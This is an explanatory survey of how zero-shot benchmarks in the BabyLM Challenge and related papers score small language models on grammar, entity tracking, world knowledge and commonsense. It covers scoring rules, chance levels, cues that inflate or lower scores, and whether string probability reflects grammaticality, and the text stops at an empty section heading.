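# Zero-shot tests of grammar, entity tracking, world knowledge and commonsense in small language models: what they measure

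## Small language models and tests that need no further training

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "She locked the", it gives "door" a high probability as the next word and "of" a low one. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers set these by running a body of text through the model and correcting its predictions. The models behind today's chatbots have a great many parameters and go through much further training after pretraining. Small language models cost far less to build, so a university group can train one from scratch, change one ingredient and train it again. Linguists and cognitive scientists use them to study how much can be learned from text alone.

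A small language model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly, so researchers usually test it by comparing probabilities. They present two or more sentences, or several answers to one question, and count the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. For example, a model passes a grammar item if it gives "The dogs bark" a higher probability than "The dogs barks". The test is called zero-shot because the model gets no training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt. The score is the percentage of correct choices. With small models, several factors other than the tested ability often raise this score.

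### What a language model outputs

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words when common and fragments when rare. Different tokenizers cut in different places. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) trained two models that work out their own cuts; one learned to split "bicycle" into "b" and "icycle", the other into "bi" and "cycle". English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, the rate that Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) use in *Right Tool, Right Job*, their study of a small French model. The rate matters because some developers count their training text in tokens and others in words.

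At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole passage. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add them up:

$$\log p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.01. The sum of their natural logarithms, about −4.6, is the sentence's log-probability. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

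The formula describes a causal model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design many small models copy, is causal. A masked model such as BERT or DeBERTa is trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In "The boy opened the ___ with his key", a masked model can use "key" to predict "lock", while a causal model can use only "The boy opened the". Causal training also covers every token in the text, while masked training covers only the hidden ones. Meyer suggests this is one reason the masked version of his design was behind the causal version after 10 million words of training text, although it was ahead after 100 million.

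The formula does not fit a masked model because such a model does not read from left to right. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities the model gives the original tokens. Some models combine the two types. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a shared task for models trained on little text, trains on next-token and masked-token prediction together and can be scored either way.

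### Two senses of "small"

The term "small language model" usually covers both models with few parameters and models trained on little text, though the two have little in common.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of causal models for research. One has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but it was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. According to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), this English collection draws on 22 sources, including the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. A BabyLM model in the smaller category learns from 10 million words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the Pythia model was trained on roughly 23,000 times as much text. The gap keeps widening, as Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, released in March 2026, has 350 million parameters and was pretrained on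 28 trillion tokens.

Larger models can also be trained on little text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) includes models of 360 and 705 million parameters trained on only 10 million words. Comparing models of similar size shows what the text contributes. Wasserman and Beauchemin's French model has 125 million parameters and was trained on 92 million words, whereas BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and was trained on some 2.5 billion words. After extra training on judging whether sentences are acceptable, the French model scored 0.13 on a correlation measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. BERT-base scored 0.52. The tests and languages differed, so the comparison is rough, but the model trained on more text scored higher, as one would expect.

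Here, a model is small in parameters if it has fewer than about a billion, and small in text if it was trained on at most 100 million words. The distinction matters when interpreting results. When the 410-million-parameter Pythia model fails an item about ice floating on water, lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. But the training text of a model that learned from 10 million words may never have mentioned the fact. A small corpus makes this easier to check because a researcher can search all of it. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) built a test of knowledge about objects in which each item is labelled with how often its nouns occurred in the model's 9.9 million words of training text.

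### The BabyLM Challenge

Most research on models trained on little text comes from the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023 and held its fourth edition in 2026. The challenge invites teams to train models on roughly the amount of language a child might hear. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give the challenge's central question as how a computational system can learn language from limited input. The 2026 edition has three tracks. Strict allows at most 100 million words of training text, Strict-Small allows at most 10 million, and the new Multilingual track allows 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese in any mixture.

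Teams may assemble their own corpus or use the official one. The Strict version of the official corpus contains 28.4 million words of speech to and around children, 25.5 million from children's stories and 21.8 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversation. The corpus is closer to the language around a child than to web text, although the encyclopedia articles are an exception.

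BabyLM also limits how many words a model may process in training, counting repeats. The limit is 100 million words for a Strict-Small model and one billion for a Strict model, or about ten passes over the corpus in each case. The organisers introduced it in 2025, after finding that more computation went with higher scores in the previous edition. They considered hundreds of repeated exposures implausible for a child and unfair to teams with modest equipment. BabyLM's guidelines allow any architecture that can assign log-likelihoods or pseudo-log-likelihoods to text.

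Meyer lists the full 2026 test suite for the English tracks, which has six zero-shot tests, seven fine-tuned tasks and two comparisons with human data. The zero-shot tests fall into five families, each illustrated by an invented item.

- Grammar, in BLiMP and a supplement to it. The items are minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is acceptable: "The girls near the fountain sing" against "The girls near the fountain sings".
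- Concept properties, in COMPS: "A goose has feathers" against "A spoon has feathers". Harder items first introduce a made-up word ("A wug is a goose") and then ask about the wug.
- World knowledge in context, in EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge). One context is "Omar tipped all the water out of the jug" and the other "Omar filled the jug to the brim". The model has to match them with "The jug is empty" and "The jug is full".
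- Physical commonsense, in the English part of Global PIQA: "To stop a door from swinging shut, push a wedge under it" against "To stop a door from swinging shut, lay a wedge on top of it".
- Entity tracking, in the boxes task: "Box 1 contains the apple. Box 2 contains the lamp and the book. Move the book from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains ..." The right ending is "the apple and the book". Wrong endings could be "the apple", "the lamp", "the book" and "the apple and the lamp".

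The organisers announced Global PIQA, a hidden task, only shortly before the deadline so that nobody could tune a model to it. The human comparisons test whether a model's word probabilities help predict people's reading times, and whether it learns words in the same order as children.

### Zero-shot and fine-tuned tests

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE are the standard collections of such tasks in English. BabyLM uses seven of these tasks, including answering yes/no questions about a passage, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and working out what a pronoun refers to. The model is trained on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task and then tested.

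A score obtained after fine-tuning reflects both pretraining and the labelled examples, and their shares are hard to separate. Bylinina initialised some of a masked model's word representations from images of the things the words name, then trained the model on text as usual. Its GLUE average was about one point higher in all nine set-ups that she compared with a text-only counterpart. She left the cause open, because fine-tuning might exploit the altered starting point in ways unrelated to knowledge of objects. A zero-shot test has no fine-tuning stage, but it measures only what shows up directly in the model's probabilities. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. At 100 million words, Meyer's masked design beat an ordinary DeBERTa model by more than four points on the zero-shot average but trailed it by half a point after fine-tuning.

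The organisers would have liked to drop fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, tried replacing it with prompts and concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn from instructions or examples in a prompt. They point to evidence that the internal mechanism for such learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, whereas a Strict model that uses its whole allowance processes about 1.3 billion. They therefore kept GLUE, which requires fine-tuning, in a reduced form. They did remove the need for fine-tuning from entity tracking, by replacing the original task, in which the model wrote out the contents of a box, with a choice among five endings.

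### Chance levels

The chance level of a test is the expected score of uniform random guessing. With *k* options per item it is 100/*k* per cent, so 50 for two options and 20 for five. English Global PIQA mixes formats. As *Global PIQA* (2025) describes the benchmark, one part has 100 two-option items per language and the other 103 four-option items. BabyLM gives the two parts equal weight, so chance is the average of 50 and 25, or 37.5. (Pooling all 203 items would give 37.3, which is hardly different.)

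The table sets these levels beside Meyer's figures for the official GPT-2 baselines, in per cent correct.

| Test | Options | Chance level | Baseline, 10 million words | Baseline, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 2 | 50 | 65.2 | 74.7 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 2 | 50 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| EWoK | 2 | 50 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| COMPS | 2 | 50 | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| Entity tracking | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
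| Global PIQA (English) | 2 and 4 | 37.5 | 35.1 | 36.6 |

Random guessing on all six tests would give an average score of 42.9. The 10-million-word baseline averages 46.5, and nearly all of the difference comes from the two BLiMP tests.

Guessing also produces scores a little above and below chance, and the spread is wider when a test has fewer items. Wasserman and Beauchemin calculate that 95 per cent of random guessers would score between 47.9 and 52.1 on a two-option test with 2,200 items. All four versions of their model that they tried on EWoK scored within that range. Global PIQA has far fewer items. If they are treated as independent, the same calculation gives a range of about 31 to 44 around its chance level of 37.5. In September 2026, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a report on research that an AI system carried out on the Strict-Small track,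 compared ten leading entries. Their Global PIQA scores ran from 36.1 to 40.7, so none can be distinguished from guessing.

A no-knowledge baseline is the score that an untrained model or a simple rule obtains, and it can be far from the chance level. For example, always giving the more common of the two labels scores 68.1 on the paraphrase task MRPC, and the same rule averages 57.7 across all seven fine-tuned GLUE tasks. Comparing a GLUE score with 50 could therefore credit a model with understanding when a constant answer would score as well.

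### From a score to an ability

A score of 70 on a test of X shows that a model has X only if four conditions hold. The conditions are cumulative, so meeting the other three does not make up for failing the first.

1. The score beats the no-knowledge baseline. Bylinina tested masked models before any training, when their parameters were still random, and they scored about 42 on entity tracking, more than twice the chance level of 20. She traces this to the scoring method, which reacts to the length and frequency of the answer options. A trained masked model with a score of 40 would therefore look impressive beside chance, yet be no better than one that had never seen a sentence. Her own test of object knowledge passed the same check, with untrained models at 49 to 51 on a two-option format. The check costs almost nothing, and there is little excuse for leaving it out.

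2. No surface cue explains the score. A surface cue is a property such as word frequency, answer length or recency that picks the right answer without the tested ability. Bylinina's items swap one noun for another, as in "A cucumber is green" against "A dune is green". Had she swapped in a noun that begins with a vowel and left the article alone, the false sentence would have read "A apple", and a model could have rejected it on grammar without knowing anything about apples. She corrected the articles. Cues can also push a score down. On a French translation of the BLiMP Supplement, Wasserman and Beauchemin's model scored 34 where chance is 50, which guessing would hardly ever produce, and they trace the result to differences in word frequency.

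3. The score survives new words and formats. A model may do well on familiar sentences and lose the ability when the names or the phrasing change. Yang and colleagues found in controlled tasks that a model could recover its performance on familiar items and still fail to apply the same operation to unseen ones. Phrasing alone can matter a great deal. One of Bylinina's models scored between 62 and 66 when the colour or material of an object stood inside a longer sentence, and 47 in the shortest form, "A femur is white". If it knows that femurs are white, the knowledge is tied to certain sentence shapes.

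4. What remains is the ability named. Even when cues are out of the way, a test can measure real knowledge of the wrong kind. Wasserman and Beauchemin's French grammar test includes items on anglicisms that Quebec's language authority rejects, and their model prefers the approved form about 80 per cent of the time. It may have picked up the official norm. It may equally have learned what French words usually look like, and so give lower probabilities to borrowings with un-French endings, approved or not. Either would be knowledge of French, but only the first is what the items are about.

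Inferring from a low score that a model lacks an ability is even less reliable than inferring from a high score that it has one. Wasserman and Beauchemin expected their French-only model to score near chance on the English tests, whatever it had learned about the world. Bylinina's image-based starting point helped her model predict function words such as "not" and "every" in unseen text, but the improvement did not show up in any of the benchmarks she ran.

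## How probabilities are turned into answers

Researchers use several scoring rules to turn a model's probabilities into a choice. Two teams using different rules can report different accuracies for the same model on the same questions, so the scoring rule can make a score misleading, just as the test items can.

### Adding up and averaging

The most direct rule is the familiar sum of log-probabilities, now for an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens that follows a context $x$:

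$$S_{\text{sum}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Adding up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it, gives the log probability of the whole answer given its context. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, score answers this way on eight multiple-choice tests. Their models have 28 to 500 million parameters and were trained from scratch on up to two billion tokens.

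A grammar item usually has no context, so each candidate answer is a whole sentence, and researchers must choose which of its words to score. A causal model gives the words before the first difference the same probabilities in both sentences, so only the differing words and those after them can affect the choice. By default, the BabyLM evaluation code scores only the differing words. Meyer turned this default off for his GPT-style model, which outputs a single probability for a whole sentence. He is therefore probably comparing whole-sentence scores for his model with scores for only the differing words for the GPT-2 baseline.

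The usual alternative divides the total by the number of tokens:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\,S_{\text{sum}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the question is "What did the gardener use to water the roses?" Option A, "A bucket", has two tokens with log-probabilities of −2.0 each. Option B, "A long green hose", has four tokens at −1.5 each.

| Option | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
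| B | 4 | −6.0 | −1.5 |

The model's choice is A if answers are scored by the sum of their token log-probabilities, because the whole string "A bucket" is about seven times as probable as "A long green hose". The choice is B if they are scored by the mean, because the tokens in the longer answer are easier to predict on average.

Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The mean can instead favor long answers. In "the United States of America", the last word is almost certain given the others, so it adds a token to the divisor while barely changing the sum. The mean also depends on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer split "bucket" into "buck" and "et" and the total stayed at −4.0, option A would have a mean of −1.33 and would beat B after all. Meyer's GPT-style model avoids this dependence by adding up the probabilities of all the ways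 it allows a text to be split into tokens.

Neither the sum nor the mean is correct for every test, and some papers use both. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses the sum for number puzzles and the mean for trick questions about prices, where answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50" can differ in length. Minimal pairs largely avoid the problem, because the two sentences usually have the same length and nearly the same words.

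### Scoring masked models

Masked models call for the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) sets out its formula, in which $w_{\setminus i}$ stands for the sentence with token $i$ hidden:

$$\text{PLL}(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_{\setminus i})$$

A ten-token sentence thus requires ten copies, each with one token masked. Scored this way, BERT matched or beat GPT-2, a causal model of similar size trained on more data. But the total is not the logarithm of a sentence probability because, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) points out, the probability of a sentence does not break down into masked token probabilities. In the name "San Francisco", for example, a causal model gives "San" a low probability because it is hard to predict, and "Francisco" a high one. A masked model sees "Francisco" while it predicts "San" and "San" while it predicts "Francisco",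 so it gives both a high probability, and the total hardly reflects how unlikely the name was to appear at all.

The same thing happens inside rare words, which tokenizers cut into fragments, because each fragment is easy to guess when the rest of the word is visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the original method inflates the scores of words outside the model's vocabulary. Their correction hides the target token together with any later tokens of the same word. It did better than both the original method and hiding all of the word's tokens. The choice of method changed results even on BLiMP, where the two sentences of a pair are closely matched.

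Meyer reports that the BabyLM code still hides one token at a time, which can inflate the probability of rare words and so affect the official scores of masked models. Wrong answers made of rare words could then gain an advantage. His own masked model avoids this by hiding a whole word and computing a single probability for it. Bylinina's untrained models scored well above chance on entity tracking because of a similar sensitivity to the form of the options.

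### Answers with more than one wording

A person taking a multiple-choice test compares only the listed options, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can win even though the model favored a correct answer. They call this splitting of probability among different wordings of the same answer surface form competition.

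Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer. The measure is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of association. In logarithms it is a subtraction:

$$S_{\text{PMI}}(y\mid x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral lead-in, such as "because" or "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues first tried the probability of the answer with no lead-in, but the estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not trained to assign probabilities to isolated fragments. In the gardener example, suppose "A bucket" has a log-probability of −5.0 after the lead-in and "A long green hose" has one of −11.0. The question raises the bucket's log-probability by 1.0 and the hose's by 5.0, so the choice is B, the hose.

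Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on three benchmarks where guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the right continuation of a passage, and the other two benchmarks consist of school science questions. The "answer alone" column shows accuracy when the question is left out and the option most probable after the neutral lead-in is chosen.

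| Benchmark | Answer alone | Sum | Mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31.1 | 34.5 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 31.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.0 | 17.2 | 27.2 | 42.8 |

A different rule gives the highest score on each benchmark. On OpenBookQA, the same model scores well below chance with the sum and well above it with PMI. This is because the correct answers tend to be less common strings than the wrong ones, as the model's score of 10.0 without the question shows. The choice of rule still matters for large models. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 57.6 with the sum, 77.2 with the mean and 53.5 with PMI. Velasco and Roque's HellaSwag results, which use the sum, are therefore not comparable with results that use the mean.

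PMI gave the best results on most of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tried, and they took this as a sign that competition between wordings had been lowering the scores. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) object that accuracy can rise for other reasons, and they offer a way to calculate an upper limit on the competition. Other wordings can have taken at most the probability left over after adding up the probabilities of all the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if the whole remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45.

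The check works well for models that put most of their probability on the listed options. For instruction-trained models, a prompt that listed the options and included two solved examples reduced the share of items that competition could have affected to 5 per cent or less. The check is much less useful for the models in BabyLM. In the gardener example, the two options together have a probability of about 0.02. The remaining 0.98 is on other strings, so the check cannot rule out an effect of competition.

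Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that listing the options in the prompt can lower the accuracy of models trained only to predict the next token, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. PMI helped mainly when the prompt did not list the options, which is how researchers usually test small models. However, PMI penalizes answers that suit many different questions, because they have a high probability after the neutral lead-in and so lose more in the subtraction.

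A cleaner solution is to score the same string each time and vary the text before it. Holtzman and colleagues did this with a test of causes and effects by scoring the premise after each candidate answer. Because the scored text was identical for both options, its length and wording could not give either one an advantage, and all the scoring rules performed well.

### Asking the model

Researchers can't reliably avoid these complications by asking the model a question and reading its reply. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow the question with another question or the next line of a quiz. Even a model that does reply has to interpret the request and then report on its own predictions, and either step can go wrong.

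Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much information is lost when researchers ask a model about its predictions instead of measuring its probabilities directly. To find out whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that understood the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases. Hu and Levy compared the two methods on three instruction-trained Flan-T5 models (80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. For every task they used the direct measurement and three prompts: a simple question, an instruction, and a longer question that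 put more text between the sentence and the answer.

The first task was to predict the last word of 384 plain factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023. The second used 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two tasks drew on 735 minimal pairs from two grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP. One prompted the model to judge whether a single sentence was good English, and the other showed it both sentences and prompted it to choose the better one.

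Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. One of the few exceptions was a small model, the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5, which predicted final words best when it received an instruction. That model was trained to follow instructions, so its result is weak evidence about small models that have only been pretrained. Answers to prompts agreed less with the direct measurements as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Showing both sentences at once helped every model that was above chance.

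A bigger exception came from a preliminary test in Mandarin. On pairs of Chinese sentences, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 with each of the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English handles Chinese sentences poorly without context, and that the Chinese text of the prompt helped. So direct measurement can also underestimate a model. They conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, but they do not argue against prompts in general.

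### Task demands and model size

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the extra work that a test imposes on top of the ability it targets. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank asked whether language models show the same pattern, and in particular whether task demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

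They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In two domains, number-pattern puzzles and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, they compared writing the answer with choosing between given answers. In the other two, they compared a prompted question with a direct probability measurement. One was predicting the last word of a passage, and the other was judging grammar on minimal pairs that included 650 from BLiMP. Where the result was an accuracy, they measured the demand gap as a difference in log odds. If $a_{\text{low}}$ is the accuracy on the version with fewer demands and $a_{\text{high}}$ the accuracy on the version with more, then

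$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}}-\log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

The logarithms stretch differences near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 80 to 90 per cent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 60. For last-word prediction, the gap was the difference between the two log-probabilities of the correct word.

The gap was smaller for larger models, and this effect was statistically significant in three of the four domains. The evidence was strong for last-word prediction (p = 0.005) and number patterns (p = 0.009), borderline for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant for the trick questions. A second experiment tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. Its abilities showed up earlier on the test versions with fewer demands, for both number patterns (p = 0.008) and last-word prediction (p < 0.0001).

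These results are only suggestive for models below a billion parameters, because the smallest model in the study had a billion. Hu and Frank left out models such as GPT-2 to ensure reasonable performance. The Pythia family did not fit the pattern, as its gap stayed roughly flat from 1 to 12 billion parameters. On the grammar questions, Pythia and OLMo models were close to chance at every size when prompted, which leaves little room for a trend. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia's results may be due to its training data, which was about a tenth as large as that of the other families.

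Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) extended the comparison to smaller models in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, using short stories in which a character moves objects between containers. They either asked where an object was or compared the probabilities of two continuations, one of which fitted the story. Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters scored at or below chance on the questions. By direct comparison, where chance is 50 per cent, scores rose steadily from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 at 12 billion. The question format therefore hid little ability in the smallest model but a great deal in the larger ones. Human participants did almost equally well in both formats, scoring 75.3 per cent when they recalled the place and 79.3 when they chose between two answers.

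The same study separates the ability to follow a story from the skill of answering questions about it. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable replies, raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on direct questions by as much as 52.4 points. It did not improve their probability-based scores, and the one-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5 to 78.0. Instruction tuning seems to have taught the models mainly how to deliver an answer, because learning to follow the stories should have raised both scores.

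### Prompting at the scale of BabyLM

Prompting is even less promising for models trained on 100 million words or fewer. The BabyLM organisers gave up on prompts in 2025 because such models do not reliably pick up a task from the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues connect this ability, called in-context learning, with induction heads, which are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. When a prompt contains several solved examples, an induction head can carry the pattern over to the next one.

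The organisers take their threshold of 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens for these components from Olsson and colleagues (2022). A Strict-Small model trains on about a twentieth of the lower figure, and a Strict model reaches about half of it only by repeating its text. It is unclear whether repeated text counts as much as new text towards the threshold. The organisers call it an exciting prospect that better training methods could produce the mechanism from less data.

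CLASS-IT, a 2025 Strict entry trained to follow instructions, averaged 52.9 on the language tasks, while the organisers' plain GPT-2 baseline averaged 55.4. This was not a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to expect that small models will do better after learning to follow instructions.

### Whether direct scoring is too lenient

One can object that comparing probabilities makes the tests too easy, since a model passes a two-option item by giving the right answer even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one. If "arrow" gets 0.0002 after "The archer released the" and "interview" gets 0.0001, the model passes, although it would almost never write either word. Knowledge that shows up only as a small difference between two unlikely strings is of little help to anyone who wants to use the model for a task. Hu and Levy also report a theoretical version of the objection from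 the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People make slips that they can correct with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has, so he sees no reason to excuse its failures.

Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and that its answers to prompts are a kind of performance that can fall short of that competence. Hu and Frank add that a test with fewer unrelated demands is a purer test, but not necessarily an easier one. For example, larger numbers make a sum harder, while putting the same sum in a story about apples adds a reading task, so a pupil who can add may fail because of poor reading. Hu and Frank also cite West and colleagues (2024), who found that models often did better at writing answers than at choosing from fixed options. Hu and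 Frank suspect that the wrong options in that study were too tempting, since its designers had chosen them to be difficult.

The reply is convincing about models that fail unfairly because of the prompt, but less so about models that score well. Removing the prompt's demands does not correct for word frequency or answer length, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that a fixed set of options can introduce such effects. They also define task demands informally. They count a format as undemanding when it resembles next-word prediction or limits the possible answers, so the judgement that such a format is the purer test rests partly on intuition.

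How much the leniency matters depends on the purpose of the test. Pythia 12B picks the right continuation of a story nine times out of ten but cannot generate the object's location. That is a failure for a company that wants an assistant, but for a linguist studying what a model can learn from text alone, the question behind BabyLM, the model's success at picking continuations is the informative result, provided that nothing in the options reveals the answer.

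## Whether probability can show knowledge of grammar

Scoring grammar by probability assumes that grammatical sentences are more probable than ungrammatical ones. Linguists have had reason to doubt this since 1957, when Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had written the sentence before and it makes no sense, so an estimate based on which words usually occur together would have put its probability near zero. English speakers still hear it as well formed, and they reject the same words in reverse order. If people can tell the two orders apart without relying on probability, a score based on probability may measure something other than grammar.

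### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible, probable

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of the language. It is acceptable if it sounds right to native speakers, which researchers often measure with ratings from 1 to 7. It is plausible if it describes something that could well happen. Its probability is the chance of meeting exactly that string of words in text, which depends on grammar and plausibility but also on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

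These properties often go together, but any of them can occur without the others. Most of the examples below come from Katzir's (2026) lecture *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, in which he explains why he considers language models poor theories of human language.

| Sentence | Grammatical | Plausible | Acceptable | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes | yes | yes |
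| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | yes | no | in part | no, when Chomsky wrote it |
| The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran | yes | more or less | no | no |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes | often passes unnoticed | fairly |

The mouse sentence follows the rules for nesting one clause inside another, but readers lose track of who did what. Linguists therefore treat acceptability as imperfect evidence of grammaticality.

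Because a sentence's probability depends on more than grammar, a model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one even when it has learned the relevant rule. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia". For the same reason, a model might give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", even if it has learned how "herself" works.

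### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues set out to establish when a comparison does isolate grammar. They begin with how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, either according to the rules or with an error. The same string can arise in several ways, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\;\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

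Here $s$ is the string, $m$ is a possible message, and $g$ is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. $P(m)$ is the probability that somebody wants to express $m$, $P(g\mid m)$ is the probability that they get the grammar right or wrong when expressing it, and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is the probability that they then write $s$.

The sum is of little use without further assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and that each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. Because English can describe the same event in more than one way ("Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents"), they count the choice of wording as part of the message. They assume that errors are rare, with a small probability $\epsilon$ that hardly varies from message to message, though they acknowledge that heavily nested sentences probably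 invite more errors than others. They also assume that an ungrammatical string is usually one error away from what the writer intended, and that each error multiplies its probability by $\epsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of different errors possible at that point. The string under test must also not have close neighbours with vastly more probable messages, because it could then be explained as a slip in expressing one of those.

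Under these premises most of the sum becomes negligible. A grammatical string $s$ gets nearly all its probability from its own message $m^*$. An ungrammatical string $s'$ gets its probability from the messages of grammatical strings one error away, and in a well-matched pair this is a roughly constant multiple of $P(m^*)$:

$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m^*)$$
$$\log P(s')\approx\log P(m^*)+\log\epsilon+\log A$$

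The constant $A$ covers the number of possible errors and the weight of the neighbouring messages. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term, so the difference depends only on the penalty for the error. This is the formal argument for testing grammar with minimal pairs.

Hu and colleagues illustrate it with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People mention the moon most often, a moon less often, and several moons rarely. The other five strings are ungrammatical. "A moon emerge" differs from "A moon emerges" by one word and from the other grammatical strings by two, so its most likely message is clear and the two make a good pair.

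GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The equation accounts for this because the faulty string is also one error away from "The moon emerges", whose message is far more common. Suppose writers make an error in 2 per cent of sentences and each sentence has three possible errors. Any particular error then lowers the probability by a factor of about 150 (3 divided by 0.02), so the grammatical sentence is more probable unless its message is more than 150 times rarer than the message behind the faulty one. Messages about several moons may well be that rare.

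Hu and colleagues still count these two strings among the seven minimal pairs in their example, because they differ in one word. This fits poorly with their definition, which requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely attempt to express the same message as its grammatical partner. Agreement errors are prone to this problem, because either the noun or the verb could be the mistake. Two strings that differ by one letter may therefore be attempts at different messages.

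### Three predictions

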